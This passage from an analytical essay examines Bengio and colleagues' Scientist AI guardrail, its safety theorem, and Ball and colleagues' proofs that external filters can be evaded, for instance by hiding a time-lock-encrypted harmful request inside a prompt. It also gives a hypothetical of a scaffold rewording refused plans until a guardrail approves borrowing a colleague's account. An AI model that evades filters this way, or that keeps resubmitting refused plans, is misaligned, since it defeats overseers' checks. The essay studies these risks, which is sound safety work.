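where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)) and α is a threshold. With α = 0.1, the scaffold would withhold an action that raised the chance of harm from 1 in a million to 1.2 in a million, since the difference is about 0.18.

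Lu and Bengio apply this to a scaffold that is about to deploy a software patch. The Predictor estimates whether the patch will repair the vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness, and the scaffold compares the estimates with safety thresholds set in advance. But refusing a patch is also risky because it leaves the old vulnerability open. The safety analysis in the 2026 paper assumes that withholding is the cautious option, so it doesn't directly cover such cases.

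Small increases can also add up. Suppose each of 100 actions raises the log-odds of harm by 0.099. Every action passes, but together they raise the log-odds by 9.9, which takes the chance of harm from one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that limiting each action doesn't by itself limit the whole sequence, and they suggest setting a total risk budget across the system's actions.

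### What the safety theorem proves

With enough computing power, training should bring the Predictor close to the posterior. The system is then safe if the guardrail works well enough using the posterior's own estimates. Before the Predictor gets that close, training might produce one that systematically underestimates harm. The main theorem in the 2026 paper gives an upper bound on the probability of this.

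The theorem calls a Predictor *dangerous* if releasing it behind its own guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen amount. It groups all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band under random initialisation, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share. At every step of training,

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R.

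The theorem holds because, after training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C · R, so the average over all bands can't be higher. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If C is instead a billion, the bound is 1, so the theorem rules nothing out. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit.

Nearly everything therefore depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of Predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

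This figure is an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, the number could be very different, as with voters who share a misconception. One misunderstanding, such as treating gradual flattery as harmless, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If one Predictor in a thousand had that misunderstanding and it was enough to cause the harm, R would be at least about 0.001, regardless of the number of users.

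Their argument that C is small is more persuasive. Training that ignores consequences contains no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues note that dangerous Predictors might not be rare if the errors they need have little effect on the training loss. They also say that nobody can calculate R or C directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors in a search would show that R is large, but finding none wouldn't prove that it is small.

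The theorem also measures harm by the posterior rather than by what would actually happen. If the data contain no evidence that an action is dangerous, a Predictor that approves it doesn't count as dangerous.

### A non-agentic part in an agentic system

Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees cover only the Predictor. A scaffold may combine it with an untrusted agentic model, and they note that the overall system "may thus be agentic even if the Predictor Q is not". The 2025 proposal describes an even simpler way to get an agentic system, in which a user repeatedly asks Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer and feeds back the result. This is the same planning loop as in the bug-fixing project, but with a better forecaster.

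| Part or system | Chosen because of its outcome? | Does the choice persist? |
|---|---|---|
| A service that learned from test results | Yes, in training | In weights |
| An open agency choosing a plan | Yes, a predicted one | In its records, if anyone keeps them |
| The Predictor | No, if training works as intended | No |
| A planning scaffold that uses the Predictor | Yes, a predicted one | In the project's record and any access gained |

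The theorem does not cover agentic scaffolds, prompts written to fool the Predictor, or groups of interacting Predictors, and a collective could involve all three. Suppose a project can meet its deadline only by borrowing a colleague's account, and the guardrail has an independent 1% chance of missing the problem each time the scaffold rewords the plan. A scaffold that keeps trying has a 63% chance of getting the plan approved within 100 attempts, compared with 3% for one that stops after three refusals. An honest Predictor is therefore not enough if the scaffold keeps rewording plans that were refused.

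### Why keep the untrusted model?

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, argue that filters outside a model can't guarantee safety. Their main proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, a message that is quick to lock but takes a set amount of computing to open. A standard puzzle requires calculating

r^(2ᵗ) mod n,

where n is the product of two large primes. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to square r about t times in sequence, and extra processors don't help. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut.

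A malicious user can lock a harmful request in such a puzzle and hide it in the random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The language model in the proof has time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but a much faster filter doesn't run long enough to solve it. The filter can't tell the prompt from a harmless one, so it can't block the attack without also blocking ordinary users.

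| What the filter does | What Ball and colleagues assume | Which filters fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those much faster than the model |
| Rejects prompts | The model shares a secret key with the attacker, or has a public one, and standard encryption works | All that run in polynomial time |
| Rejects outputs | Time-lock puzzles exist, and some harm is very hard to recognise | All efficient ones, even if slower than the model |
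| Rewrites prompts | A watermark can survive the rewriting | Efficient ones limited to those edits |

These theorems show only that some models can defeat such filters. There is no obvious reason to expect an imitation-trained model to search its prompts for locked messages unless someone has built that behaviour into it. Ball and colleagues accept that their models are contrived, but reply that attackers have exploited flaws that once looked purely theoretical, as in the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through an Ethereum smart contract.

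The result about outputs seems further from practice. In its proof, an output is harmful because of a message that no efficient program could unlock. Such an output could do damage only if the world in effect responded to the solution of a puzzle that no practical computer could solve.

Ball and colleagues also criticise Scientist AI directly. The 2025 proposal requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it guards, so the proof about faster filters does not apply to it. But Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with a trustworthy guardrail that capable would use the untrusted model at all, since the two would probably cost about the same to run.

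One reply is that judging a plan differs from finding it. If an untrusted model writes 1,000 patches and a test suite rejects all but one, the guardrail only has to check that one. Even if it uses as much compute per call as the model, it adds only 0.1% to the total. The untrusted model may also have learned through practice to write good patches, while the Predictor has only learned to estimate probabilities. This answers the question about compute, but a wider search still gives the guardrail more chances to approve a bad plan.

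Ball and colleagues also say that agency is sometimes indispensable, because some actions can only be judged by carrying them out. That seems too strong, since a person or a fixed program can run an experiment and record what happened without the judge wanting any particular result. In the 2026 paper's design, which doesn't mention their critique, the scaffold could search databases and run code in this way, provided that the results are used only to help the Predictor answer the current question.

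### Will anyone build them?

A safe design won't matter much if agents do the same work better. The writer Gwern Branwen predicted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems limited to giving advice would lose to systems that act. Agents are worth more to their owners because they don't have to wait for a person to approve each step. He also expected agents to become more intelligent, because a system that learns from results can learn which data to study, which calculations to run and which tools to use.

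The computer scientist Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) seems to support the same conclusion. Sutton argued that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use more computing power had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge, for example in chess, Go and speech recognition. A scaffold in which people have assigned the roles of proposing, evaluating and acting looks like the sort of design that more general methods eventually outperform.

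However, readable designs can also use more computing power. An open agency can generate and criticise more plans, and the Predictor can average over more of the Explainer's suggestions. Sutton's lesson favours search and learning, but it does not require a system to learn from its effects on the world. His argument applies more strongly to hand-written scaffolds, since the Conductor and the puppeteer both learned from rewards how to organise their workers.

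Gwern's point about intelligence is harder to answer. Bengio and colleagues would allow a learned component to choose tools, as long as it is rewarded for better prediction rather than for some effect in the world. That might work well for scientific questions, but it is less promising for negotiation or running a company, where much of the skill comes from trial and error. The 2025 proposal accepts that commercial and military competition favours more autonomous systems and concludes that only global coordination would solve the problem.

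Developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026, which mostly supports Gwern's view on training. Cursor frequently retrains its coding model on data from real use, and this is close to the opposite of consequence-invariant training.

The evidence on organisation is more favourable to Drexler. AlphaEvolve keeps its evaluator separate from the models that write programs, and Ball and colleagues list Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies that offer separate filters for prompts or outputs. So developers are willing to separate roles, but they fill many of them with models that learned from results.

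Companies would probably adopt the guardrail part of Scientist AI first, because they could keep their agents. The 2025 proposal includes a short-term version of the guardrail that fine-tunes an existing frontier model to estimate risks. This would be much quicker to build than a new Predictor, but it would start from a model that may already have had outcome-based training. A company whose agents were losing business to less cautious ones could also speed them up by raising α, without changing the model that estimates the risk.
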